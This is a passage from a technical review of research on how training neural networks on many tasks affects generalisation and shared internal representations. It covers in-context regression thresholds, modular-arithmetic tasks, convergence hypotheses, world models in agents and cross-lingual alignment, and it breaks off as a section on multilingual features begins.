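ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

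Here Eᵢ is training task i's sum of squared errors on the pairs, and σ² is the noise variance. No predictor has a lower average error on the training tasks.

The generalising predictor is ridge regression. It assumes only that w comes from the bell-shaped distribution that also produced the training tasks:

ŵ = (X′X + σ²I)⁻¹X′y

X holds the inputs, with one row per pair, y holds the answers, and I is the identity matrix. This predictor is the best possible one for new tasks from that distribution.

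In one dimension, each task is a single number w. Suppose the training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the new task is w = 2. The input contains the noise-free pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). The squared errors total 5 for w = 1 and 45 for w = −1, so the memorising predictor puts almost all its weight on w = 1. The generalising predictor estimates w as (1×2 + 2×4) / (1² + 2² + 0.25), or about 1.90. For a new input of 3, the memorising predictor gives 3 and the generalising predictor gives 5.71, while the right answer is 6. More pairs won't help the memorising predictor, because w = 1 will keep fitting better than w = −1.

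If the task is instead w = 1, with the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2), the memorising predictor correctly gives 3 and the generalising predictor gives 2.86. So memorising is better on the training tasks.

With only one training task, the memorising predictor doesn't use the pairs, so a single-task control can do well in training without learning regression. Researchers instead vary the number of training tasks and keep the total amount of training fixed.

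### Where memorising gives way

Raventós and colleagues mainly used tasks with eight weights, up to 16 pairs per input, and an eight-layer transformer. Every run in the main comparison used 128 million training sequences, regardless of the number of tasks they came from.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error on those tasks closely matched the memorising predictor's, and the transformer did poorly on new tasks. With more training tasks, its error moved gradually towards the generalising predictor's. It did much better than the memorising predictor on new tasks but worse on the training tasks, so its training loss was higher than if it had memorised them.

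Because the total number of training sequences was fixed, a network with 64 tasks trained on two million sequences of each, while one with 32,768 tasks trained on only about 3,900 of each, which might have been too few to memorise them. Raventós and colleagues therefore doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra data made the network's predictions less like the generalising predictor's, as expected. Between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the effect reversed, and more data about the same tasks made the network better at new ones. They call the point of reversal the task diversity threshold.

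Alternatively, the network may still have been memorising, but imprecisely. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each task in the memorising predictor with a spread of similar tasks, and chose the width of the spread that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this modified predictor.

The threshold for linear regression varies with the size of the network, the strength of weight decay and the number of weights per task. In a smaller, four-layer network, it lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Stronger weight decay also lowered it, though the networks then performed worse. In a larger network, the threshold roughly doubled each time the number of weights per task doubled, from about 16,000 tasks at eight weights to 65,000 at 32. Memorising would require faster growth, since the number of tasks needed to cover a space densely grows exponentially with its dimension.

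The error changes gradually as the number of tasks grows from 64 to tens of thousands. Raventós and colleagues infer that the switch would become perfectly sharp with unlimited data per task, because extra data pushes networks on the two sides of the threshold in opposite directions. They are extrapolating from runs that differed at most fourfold in data.

### An exact theory with a much lower threshold

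Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated the switch for a simpler network. It has a single attention layer without the usual normalisation or feed-forward network. They measured the gap between its error on new tasks and its error on training tasks. If there is no noise, and the number of weights, the number of pairs and the amount of training data all become very large in the right proportions, the result is simple:

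gap = 1 − k/d if k is less than d, and 0 if k is greater than d

Here k is the number of training tasks and d is the number of weights per task. A plausible reading is that k tasks vary in at most k directions. With 60 tasks in 100 dimensions, on average 40% of a new task's squared length lies in directions that no training task used, so the network could not have learned about them. This gives a gap of 0.4.

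The corner at k = d is sharp only in that limit. With a finite number of pairs and finite training data, the gap shrinks smoothly, and for large k it is roughly proportional to d/k. Some steps in the derivation are heuristic, but simulations agreed with the formulas. In small transformers with ordinary attention, the gap also closed near k = d, and even a little earlier.

For tasks with eight weights, the switch comes at eight training tasks in this theory, while Raventós and colleagues put it above 16,000. The main reason is probably that the theory's simplified network cannot represent the memorising predictor, because a single linear attention layer cannot compute the exponential weighting it needs. The result then depends only on whether the training tasks cover every direction. The eight-layer transformer used by Raventós and colleagues can store thousands of tasks, and their threshold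 is the number of tasks above which more data no longer moves the network towards storing them. Both thresholds grow roughly in proportion to the number of weights, at about one task per weight in the theory and 2,000 per weight in Raventós and colleagues' results. A task count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which network was used and how the threshold was defined.

### Covering more of the task space

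In these experiments, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested tasks from a region that training had left out. Each task was defined by a weight vector of length 1, which is a point on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. Each network was trained only on points within a certain angle of a fixed "pole", where 90° covers half the sphere and 180° covers all of it. Most of these networks received a new task with every sequence, so the number of tasks was practically unlimited and only the coverage changed.

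Below about 120°, the networks did well inside their training region and worse outside it, although they showed some transfer from 45° upwards. From about 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks nearly opposite the pole. The switch moved to about 135° when Goddard and colleagues added noise to the answers. Changing the number of layers or dimensions had no clear effect on it.

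In ten dimensions, the region within 120° of the pole covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, because most of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator. The region within 135° covers over 99%. The networks therefore extrapolated only to the small remaining part, though with training tasks limited to 120°, a test task 175° from the pole was still at least 55° from any of them. The result in three dimensions is more impressive, since the region within 120° covers only 75% of the surface. The tested angles were 15° apart, which limits how precisely we can locate the switch or tell how sharp it is.

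With only a few pairs in the input, networks trained on a narrow region predicted tasks from that region better than ordinary least squares, the standard method that makes no assumption about w. They did better because the training region already ruled out most possible weights.

Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks with different combinations of coverage and task count, from four tasks to 2,048. Networks trained on a few tasks scattered over a wide region failed even on new tasks inside that region. Networks trained on many tasks from a narrow region solved new tasks inside it but not outside. Only networks trained on many tasks from a wide region solved new tasks everywhere. When coverage is plotted against task count, the boundary between the last two outcomes is diagonal, which suggests that more of one kind of diversity can partly make up for less of the other.

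### Functions that were not on the list

Regression weights vary continuously, so a network can get a new task partly right by treating it as a similar old one. This mostly doesn't work in modular arithmetic. *Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on functions of the form z = ax + by modulo 29. Each pair (a, b) defines one of 841 tasks, and every input contains up to 32 examples of a single task.

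Two well-chosen examples are enough to identify the function. If x = 1 and y = 0 give 5, and x = 0 and y = 1 give 7, then a = 5 and b = 7. For x = 2 and y = 3, the answer is 5 × 2 + 7 × 3 = 31, which is 2 modulo 29. A network that only matches inputs against a list of memorised tasks will fail here if (5, 7) isn't on the list.

Six-layer networks started to solve unseen tasks when trained on about 256 tasks, or 30% of the total. They also needed enough different combinations of x and y in training. Without these, some networks could solve new tasks only for combinations they had trained on. As in regression, performance on the training tasks fell as performance on new tasks rose, especially in two-layer networks.

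He et al. had to arrange the training data carefully to get this result. They chose tasks in groups of four, forming rectangles in the grid of possible (a, b) pairs. Every batch included each training task equally often and used the same inputs for all of them. The networks didn't learn any tasks when batches were composed randomly. A follow-up on the same functions, *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026), also uses structured task selection and shared inputs, so we can't infer from it how many tasks a less orderly training set would need.

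### Whether the general solution lasts

With 256 training tasks, the six-layer network's accuracy on unseen tasks rose and then fell during training. Four-layer networks trained on 256 tasks kept some ability to solve unseen tasks to the end of training, and six-layer networks trained on 512 tasks did not lose it. He et al. stopped training early for their map of outcomes, so the map shows which networks could solve new tasks at some point, including some that would have lost that ability with more training.

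Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the switch and the fading as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They studied linear regression, a classification task, and an urn task in which the network predicts the colour of the next ball from the previous draws. In all three, the network's output was close to a mixture of the memorising and generalising predictors. They model the log odds of the memorising predictor as

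η = γN^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

and its share of the mixture as 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), so the two predictors contribute equally when η is 0. N is the amount of training, and γ and α are fitted constants. ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in loss on the training tasks. ΔK is a penalty for its extra complexity, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, with a third fitted constant to adjust the scale.

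The memorising predictor has to store a list of every training task, so ΔK grows with the number of tasks. Its advantage in fit, ΔL, shrinks as tasks are added, because they fill more of the task space and the two predictors give increasingly similar answers. Early in training, when N is small, the complexity penalty outweighs this advantage, and the network behaves like the simpler generalising predictor. Later the advantage in fit outweighs the penalty, and the network gradually shifts to behaving like the memorising predictor.

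Suppose γ is 1, α is 0.5, ΔL is 0.1 and ΔK is 50. The two predictors have equal weight when √N = 500, after 250,000 steps. If doubling the number of tasks halves ΔL and doubles ΔK, they have equal weight when √N = 2,000, after four million steps. The fading would then come after 16 times as many steps. These numbers are made up, but Wurgaft and colleagues found that the delay grows faster than the number of tasks.

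With its three constants fitted to part of the data, the formula accounted on average for 97% of the variation in the networks' regression outputs, including under conditions left out of the fit. It predicts a smooth change, fastest near the point where the predictors are level, and the networks behaved this way. Wider networks memorised more, which corresponds to a smaller penalty for complexity in the fitted formula. This agrees with the lower threshold that Raventós and colleagues found in their small network. However, the fit covers only the networks' outputs on training tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave extending it to new tasks for future work.

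They also dispute the claim that, above the threshold, longer training only brings a network closer to the generalising predictor. In their urn experiments, networks trained on many tasks still drifted slowly towards memorising. Raventós and colleagues found no such drift above the threshold when they extended runs of their small network to two million steps. Both findings could be right if fading takes longer than two million steps in that network. Raventós and colleagues also lowered the learning rate towards the end of each run, which may have slowed any late change. In the formula, the time to fading approaches infinity as the two predictors become indistinguishable, so the general solution may sometimes last however long training continues, but for most settings we only know that it lasted until the run ended.

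### Fewer examples when tasks share a structure

Joint training can also reduce the number of examples that a new task needs in the input. In *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained one transformer on quadratic functions of five inputs, which have 21 coefficients. They trained another only on mixtures of two fixed combinations of the quadratic terms, so each task had two unknown numbers. The data did not identify the two combinations. The table shows the average squared error on tasks with this hidden structure, with ridge regression on all 21 coefficients for comparison.

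| Examples in the input | Transformer trained on all quadratics | Transformer trained on the hidden structure | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.078 | 0.677 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.031 | 0.478 |
| 16 | 0.355 | 0.017 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 0.267 | 0.016 | 0.038 |

With four examples, the second transformer had less than an eighth of the error of either the first transformer or ridge regression. It had learned the shared structure in training and needed the examples only to estimate two numbers. The first transformer is a poor baseline at 20 examples, where its error was seven times that of ridge regression, but at four examples the two had about the same error. The second transformer would presumably do badly on quadratics outside its two-dimensional family, much like the narrowly trained networks of Goddard and colleagues.

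Shi and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the error for a broad class of task families. Ignoring logarithms, it is of the order of the larger of two terms:

n^(−1/3) and (n² / Γ)^(2/(q+2))

n is the number of examples in the input, and Γ is the number of training prompts, each with its own randomly chosen task. The number q grows with the dimension of the task family and of the inputs. If q is 8, the second term halves when training uses 32 times as many tasks, and if q is 18, it takes 1,024 times as many. Once there are enough training tasks, only the first term matters, and it doesn't depend on the dimension. This bound falls smoothly and contains no threshold. The real error may be much lower, so the bound can't tell us how many tasks a particular network needs.

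### New tasks of the same kind

In all these experiments, a new task differs from the training tasks only in the values of a few hidden numbers, such as eight weights or the coefficients a and b. A network that has learned a general method for finding those numbers can use the same method when they change. Sorting, for example, would require a different computation from weighted sums, and training on linear regression tasks, however many, hasn't been shown to produce it. These results also differ from cases such as Park's crossing task, which the network failed to learn alone but learned when it trained on examples of that task together with others.

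Transfer can fail even within one family of tasks. Goddard and colleagues point to earlier work in which transformers failed on regression tasks whose weight vectors were orthogonal to those of every training task. They suggest that such tasks are too dissimilar, because the inner product that measures similarity is zero. The theory of Lu and colleagues suggests, more specifically, that transformers fail because these tasks lie in a direction that none of the training tasks used. By contrast, even a narrow region on Goddard's sphere contains tasks that vary in every direction.

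Other changes affect the inputs but not the task. Goddard and colleagues cite a study in which transformers failed when the distribution of x changed, and suggest that its training inputs were too uniform. *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical example with linear regression. For certain training distributions, a deep network can have no training error but a large error after a tiny shift in how the inputs vary. The shift needed gets exponentially smaller with depth. In this paper, "task diversity" means the variety of input distributions, so the results don't apply to the thresholds for the number of weight vectors.

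Goddard and colleagues also cite experiments that changed the kind of rule connecting x to y. Transformers largely failed at these new rules, even after training on a variety of tasks. Of these tests, this one comes closest to requiring a new kind of skill.

For language models, it is often unclear which of these cases applies. Translating into a new language might need only new values within a familiar method, or a method the model lacks. Raventós and colleagues note that it is also unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks and measure their diversity, so a threshold from linear regression can't be converted into a number of documents or instructions.

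## Theory: why solving many tasks should produce a common representation

Several of these experiments found more orderly or more similar representations after joint training, but only in particular networks on particular tasks. There are three theoretical arguments for why this should happen in general. All three go from what a system can do to what information it must hold. That step is fairly secure, but it is harder to show that the representation will be *common*, because a network can store the same information in many ways.

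### Locating a point from its distances

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, considered a system that answers several yes-or-no questions about a hidden point with D coordinates. The system receives a series of noisy measurements of the point, all distorted by the same fixed function. Each task has its own straight boundary through the space, and the question is which side the point is on. The system gives a probability of "yes" for every task at once.

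In a two-dimensional example, one task is to decide whether z₁ is above 0, and another is to decide whether z₁ + z₂ is above 0. All positions are equally likely beforehand, and the average of the measurements has an error with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If the average lies on the positive side of the line z₁ = 0, at a distance of 1, the correct probability that z₁ is above 0 is 84%. If it lies on the positive side of the line z₁ + z₂ = 0, at a distance of √2, the correct probability that z₁ + z₂ is above 0 is 92%.

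Someone who knew only these two probabilities could work out the point. The 84% implies a distance of 1 from the first line, so z₁ = 1. The 92% implies a distance of √2 from the second line. That distance is (z₁ + z₂)/√2, so z₁ + z₂ = 2 and z₂ = 1. The point is therefore (1, 1). The first probability alone would fit any point with z₁ = 1, such as (1, −5) or (1, 30).

The general formula does the same for any number of tasks:

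μ = (C′C)⁻¹C′ [(σ/√t) · Φ⁻¹(p) + b]

Here μ is the best estimate of the point after t measurements with noise σ, and p holds the probabilities for all the tasks. Φ⁻¹ converts each probability into a distance in standard deviations. Each row of C is a unit vector perpendicular to one boundary, and b holds the boundaries' distances from the origin.

This works only if the probabilities are exactly right and the perpendicular directions span all D dimensions, which takes at least D tasks. Lu and colleagues' theory of in-context regression gives the same count. There also has to be some noise. Without it, every correct probability is 0 or 1, which shows which side of the boundary the point is on but not how far away it is, so two tasks would only narrow the point down to one of four regions.

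Vafidis and colleagues also show that the estimate is roughly linear in the network's activations. A network usually computes each probability by applying the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, to a weighted sum of its last activations. The sigmoid closely resembles Φ, so the distances, and therefore the coordinates, are approximately weighted sums of the activations. The theorem guarantees that the directions for different coordinates are at right angles only when the number of randomly placed tasks is much larger than D.

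The theorem holds for any architecture because the activations determine the outputs and the outputs determine the point, so the activations must determine the point. But it would also hold for two single-task networks placed side by side and treated as one, because their combined activations determine both distances. The theorem therefore establishes that the information is present and easy to read just before the output, but not that the tasks share any of the computation that produced it.

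Real networks are never exactly optimal. If a network's errors on different tasks are independent and average to zero, the error in the estimated point shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of tasks. But errors on related tasks may well not be independent, and then extra tasks would help less.

### What the networks learned

Vafidis and colleagues tested the theorem on recurrent networks, which carry a state from one time step to the next; on LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with a more elaborate memory; and on a one-layer transformer of the GPT-2 design. They trained five networks for each configuration. To check whether the coordinates were linearly readable, they fitted a linear probe on three quadrants of the plane and tested it on the fourth.

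In the recurrent networks, the probe explained a median of 96% of the variation in the held-out quadrant, compared with 97% when it was trained on all four. Noise in the 20 measurements limits even a perfect system to about 97.6%, so the networks were close to the best possible result.

The effect of the number of tasks roughly matched the theorem. Probes did badly when there were fewer tasks than hidden coordinates and improved once the numbers were equal. From that point on, the transformers were almost perfect, and their directions for different coordinates were already nearly perpendicular. The recurrent networks needed many more tasks to achieve this. Noise also helped. A recurrent network trained on three tasks with extra noise did about as well in the held-out quadrant as one trained on 12 tasks without it.

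In these experiments, the network answered every task for each input. The result changed when Vafidis and colleagues trained a recurrent network to answer only one of two tasks at a time, indicated by a cue. The tasks were to decide which of the two coordinates was larger and whether their sum was positive. The two tasks' decision boundaries cover the plane, so the correct answers to both would have determined the point. But the network handled each task in a separate region of its activation space, and the two coordinates were not decodable. This is consistent with the theorem, because the network never had to give both answers for the same input.

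That exception could matter a lot for models with a single text output, where the input usually calls for one task at a time. But doing one task per example doesn't always prevent sharing, since the transformers in Park's city experiments worked this way and still formed a map usable for several tasks.

In *On the Relationship between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021) directly compared multi-task networks with single-task controls. They used three datasets of artificial images with known underlying factors, such as shape and colour. For each dataset they created ten tasks, each requiring the network to compute a different random function of the factors. Every image had labels for all ten tasks, so the multi-task and single-task networks trained on the same images, as in Caruana's experiments.

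The joint networks scored higher on nearly all measures of disentanglement, the degree to which a network represents different factors separately. Even the best of the ten single-task networks was usually more than one standard deviation below the joint average, though each average came from only three random starts. A decoder could also rebuild recognisable images from the joint networks' activations but not from those of the single-task networks, which suggests that joint training preserved more information about the image. Maziarka and colleagues could not establish whether disentanglement improved performance, because the results differed between collections.

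The two papers measure somewhat different things. Several of the scores that Maziarka and colleagues used favour networks in which each factor has its own unit. Vafidis and colleagues only require each factor to have its own direction, and in their networks most units responded to both coordinates.

### Fewer solutions for more tasks

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Part of the argument is the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis, which states that fewer representations can handle a larger number of tasks than a smaller number, so we should expect fewer possible solutions as models learn more tasks.

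The logical part of this argument is sound if the extra tasks are added to the same list. Let Rᵢ be the set of representations that are good enough for task i. A representation that is good enough for tasks 1 to N must be in every set from R₁ to R_N, so it is also good enough for tasks 1 to M, where M < N. Adding a task therefore can't enlarge the set of solutions.

Adding a task does not always narrow the choice of representations, though. Once two distances have fixed the point (1, 1), any representation that determines this point already contains the answer to a question about a third line. An extra task narrows the choice only if it needs information that the others don't, or needs the information in a more convenient form. The argument also does not apply to unrelated lists of tasks, since ten easy tasks may rule out fewer representations than one hard task.

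The further claim is that training leads different networks to the *same* solution. Counting the possible solutions doesn't establish this, because a smaller set can still contain very different representations. One network might store z₁ and z₂ once for all its tasks, while another stores a separate copy for each task. Both could solve any number of tasks about the point.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that networks can give the same answers on their training data and still differ inside. To explain why networks should converge anyway, they propose two more hypotheses: that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, and that deep networks are biased towards simple solutions, more strongly as they get larger. If a single copy of z₁ and z₂ is simpler than many copies, this bias would favour sharing. The claim of convergence depends heavily on these two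 hypotheses, which are about how networks learn rather than how many tasks they learn.

They also give a mathematical argument for convergence in an idealised case of contrastive learners. These learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from random pairs. With perfect training, and if the world is smooth enough, the dot product of two observations' vectors equals the logarithm of the ratio between how often they occur together and how often they would by chance, plus a constant. For two events that occur together four times as often as chance, the logarithm is about 1.39. This number is the same for pictures and captions, provided that each event has exactly one picture and one caption of its own. A network trained on pictures and one trained on captions would therefore learn matching similarities between events. But the result depends on the training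 objective and the lossless data, not on the number of tasks.

### How much convergence there is

Huh and colleagues' main evidence is observational. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more of a benchmark's tasks had more similar representations. The models also differed in architecture, training objective and data, so we can't attribute the similarity to the number of training tasks. Park's experiment controlled the number of tasks, so it tests the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis more directly, and its results partly support the hypothesis.

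Huh and colleagues also compared language models with vision models, using pictures and their captions. They scored each pair of models by the average share of nearest neighbours the two have in common. If a picture's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model include two of its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model, that input scores 0.2. Better language models were more similar to vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. They leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. They add that their argument applies only to systems that do many tasks well, because a special-purpose system may do better with shortcuts that don't reflect reality.

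A low score can still be far above chance. Gröger and colleagues show that two unrelated representations share k/(n − 1) of their neighbours on average, where k is the number of neighbours and n the number of inputs. For ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.01. This chance level doesn't depend on the width of the network, so the score is more reliable than CKA for comparing models of different sizes. Picking the best pair of layers still inflates it, however.

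When Gröger and colleagues re-analysed the evidence in 2026, much of the apparent global convergence disappeared. The networks' representations still matched in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those inputs are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. Their result challenges the evidence that models converge as they grow, but not the logic of the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis.

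### A world model in an agent's choices

Another theoretical argument treats tasks as goals that an agent pursues through a series of actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who observes how a sufficiently capable agent responds to different goals can reconstruct how its environment works.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always tell which state it is in. Each action leads to each possible next state with a probability that does not change over time, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent must have at least two actions and always make the same choice in the same situation. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

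The proof uses either-or goals. As an illustration, suppose pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability, and the agent is to press it 100 times. The experimenter offers two alternatives: the door opens more than k times, or it opens at most k times. The agent has to commit to one with its first action. A capable agent commits to the likelier alternative, so if it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches about 70, the probability is about 70%. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model of the environment, with an error of no more than

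√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

where P is the true probability. If P is 0.5, an optimal agent that can handle goals of 51 steps reveals it to within 0.1. An agent with half the best possible success rate reveals it equally well if it can handle 101 steps. The relative error is much larger for rare events. With 51 steps and an optimal agent, the bound for an event with a probability of 1% is about 2 percentage points, so the agent might know almost nothing about how rare it is.

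Richens and colleagues also prove that multiple steps are necessary, since an agent can be optimal for every goal it must achieve immediately after its first action and still reveal nothing about the probabilities.

They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents trained on more experience could handle longer goals, and the average error in the recovered model fell as the theory suggests, even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) examines the same weakness. Because general agents don't perform equally well on all goals, it looks for guarantees about one transition at a time, using only goals that isolate that transition.

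The theorem doesn't establish where the world model is stored. The experimenter recovers it from the agent's choices, without looking at activations. In principle, an enormous lookup table with the best action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem, even though no two goals would share a representation. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Locating the model in a network would take probes and interventions. It is also unclear what the theorem implies for agents that can observe only part of their environment.

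The proof needs only a small set of about n goals, and Richens and colleagues suggest that this could help explain abilities that nobody trained. An agent that learns a few simple tasks well enough must have information that is in principle enough for any other task in that environment. However, the proof uses a separate algorithm to extract this information, so the agent itself may not be able to use it for a task it hasn't learned.

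### The same picture from disordered parts

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) disputes the assumption that better performance brings better internal organisation. It proposes that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network has separate mechanisms for what should be one concept, such as one way of adding numbers in physics problems and another in calculus. It is entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect each other, for instance if the neurons that change hair colour in an image generator also change the leaves in the background.

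Kumar and colleagues compare small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it on every position produces the whole image. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a project in which people repeatedly picked images that interested them and evolved the networks behind them, without a fixed target. The researchers then used gradient descent, the standard training method, to teach another network to draw the same skull.

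Each hidden neuron's activations across all the pixels also form an image, so Kumar and colleagues could inspect everything the neuron does. The evolved network had an orderly structure, while the trained one was fractured and entangled. Changing the weights of evolved networks also varied the underlying concepts in the image much better than changing the weights of trained ones.

This is strong evidence against inferring a network's internal structure from its performance, because the two networks give the same output on every pixel. It is weaker evidence against the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis, because drawing one image is a single task and the hypothesis allows many solutions when there are few tasks. A more informative test would be to train one network on many images with common parts and measure whether the fracturing decreases.

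The cause of the difference is also uncertain. The evolved network descended from networks that had drawn other images, and this history may matter as much as the absence of gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues expect fractured representations mainly in training for a single fixed objective, and they don't claim that gradient descent always produces them. Their suggestion that the problem also affects large language models is a conjecture.

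A fractured network can still satisfy the theorem of Vafidis and colleagues. If it keeps a separate estimate of the hidden point for each task, a linear probe may recover the coordinates from any one of them, so high probe accuracy won't show that there are several copies.

### Doing two tasks at the same moment

In *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020) found that shared representations helped networks learn several tasks but made them worse at carrying out those tasks simultaneously, in a single pass.

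They used a simulated drone over an ocean, with two inputs (a GPS location and a camera image) and two outputs (a position in the image and a type of object, such as a whale or a boat). Each input-output pair is a task, so there are four tasks. The drone can in principle find the position of a GPS location while identifying the object in the camera image, because these two tasks share no input or output.

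Suppose both GPS tasks use the same hidden representation of the location. One of these tasks is to predict which object is usually found there, so the representation connects to the object output. If the drone tries to identify an object in the camera image at the same time, the object output receives signals from both inputs, which may conflict, for example when the location suggests a whale but the camera shows a boat. Separate representations for each task avoid this interference, but the network has to learn each one from less data.

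Ravi and colleagues first fixed the proportion of hidden units that the tasks shared. Networks with more overlap learned faster but made more errors when they did two tasks at once. Even networks with no overlap made some errors, so shared units weren't the only source of interference. In another experiment, the networks could learn how much to share. Given the same examples in the same order, networks that trained more often on two tasks at once learned more slowly and developed less similar representations across tasks. All these networks learned all four tasks, so the experiments compare degrees of sharing and include no single-task controls.

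These results seem to conflict with those of Vafidis and colleagues, whose recurrent network formed a common map when it answered all its tasks at once and separate structures when it did one at a time. The results probably differ because Vafidis and colleagues' tasks all concerned the same hidden point, so one estimate could be used for every answer. The drone's simultaneous tasks concern different inputs, and information about one input can only interfere with the answer about the other. The starting weights may also have contributed, since Ravi and colleagues began their second experiment with networks biased towards sharing, and training on one task at a time put little pressure against sharing on those networks.

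## Large systems trained across languages, instructions and robots

Large models trained on many kinds of data do share representations between them, as the small experiments and the theory suggest. It is harder to show that joint training is the reason, because few researchers can afford the single-task control, which means retraining a large model on just one of its tasks. They use substitutes instead, such as a model trained on one language or a robot model fine-tuned without human video. The strength of the evidence depends largely on how good the substitute is.

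### What two languages need to share

Languages are the easiest case to control, since researchers can train the same network on a single language for comparison. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, trained eight-layer transformers to fill in missing words in English and one other language (French, Russian or Chinese). The training data didn't mark which sentences were translations of each other. The team then fine-tuned each model on a task using only English examples and tested it in the other language. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the models scored between 68% and 74%, compared with 33% for guessing.

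Wu and colleagues removed one shared component at a time to find out what this transfer depends on. The table shows the average change in score, in points, across the three language pairs.

| Change | Inference between sentences | Finding names | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second language's text from the web, not Wikipedia | −1.4 | −6.2 | −2.5 |
| No vocabulary in common | −1.1 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
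| Separate layers 1–3 | −3.4 | −5.3 | −2.8 |
| Separate layers 1–6 | −22.6 | −38.7 | −17.8 |
| Separate embeddings and layers 1–6 | −29.6 | −47.1 | −33.3 |

Shared weights did much more to connect the two languages than words common to both, such as "DNA" or "Paris". Those words had little effect, although many researchers had assumed they were important. Shared weights also mattered for Geva and colleagues' output heads.

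The largest drops probably overstate the effect of sharing, though. Wu and colleagues froze all the language-specific layers during fine-tuning, so a model with six of them had only two layers left to adapt, which may have made it worse at the task even in English. But weaker fine-tuning can't explain all of the drop, because it should have hurt French and Chinese about equally, and the inference score fell by 12 points in French and 31 in Chinese.

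### Languages that never trained together

Wu and colleagues also trained separate models on one language each. These models shared no weights, yet their representations of translated sentences were nearly as similar, measured by CKA, as those inside a bilingual model. The bilingual models' advantage in similarity was smallest for the most distant languages. Much of the apparent effect of joint training therefore also appears in the single-task controls.

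*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this with newer models and better baselines. The main set is nine models with 125 million parameters, each trained on a different language. For translated sentences, the average CKA between two models' last layers was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when one model's sentences were shuffled. For five larger models from different research groups, with roughly a billion parameters each, the corresponding averages were 0.71 and 0.18. An audit found at most 0.1% English in the other languages' training text, so stray English is unlikely to explain the similarity.

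Zhou and colleagues then looked for a rotation that would turn one model's activations into another's. They fitted it on about 4,000 pairs of translated sentences and tested it on about 1,000 others. After rotation, the nearest vector in the second model belonged to the correct translation 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without rotation. More flexible mappings, including a small neural network, did worse on this test.

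Two separately trained models arrange sentences in similar ways but along unrelated directions. In a bilingual model, the directions also match, so a classifier fitted to English activations works on French ones without any rotation. Joint training adds these shared directions, which are a case of cross-task emergence. The similar arrangement mostly isn't, because it also appears in models trained separately.

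Zhou and colleagues tested whether the second model can use the rotated activations by substituting them for its own. Suppose the English model is given a sentence about the capital of Japan, and the German model is given one about the capital of France. The researchers replace the German model's activations at "Frankreich" with the rotated English activations at "Japan". If the German model can use them, Tokyo should become a more likely answer.

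The probability of the donor country's capital rose in 66% to 85% of cases, depending on the target language. The figure was 76% to 98% with activations from the target model itself and about 50% with random activations that had similar statistics. The paper describes this as flipping the prediction, but its measure counts any rise in the probability of the donor's answer, even if Paris remains the most likely answer.

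Replacing France with any recognisable country might make Paris less likely and every other capital more likely. The random baseline doesn't control for this, because random activations don't represent a country. A better control would insert the rotated activations for a third country, such as Spain, and check how often Tokyo still becomes more likely. If this happens nearly as often, the rotation carries over the idea of a country but not necessarily which one.

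### Shared features inside multilingual models

The models in daily use are trained on many languages at once, and nobody has trained single-language copies for comparison. Researchers can still check whether such a model uses the same internal parts for different languages, as Anthropic did for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025).

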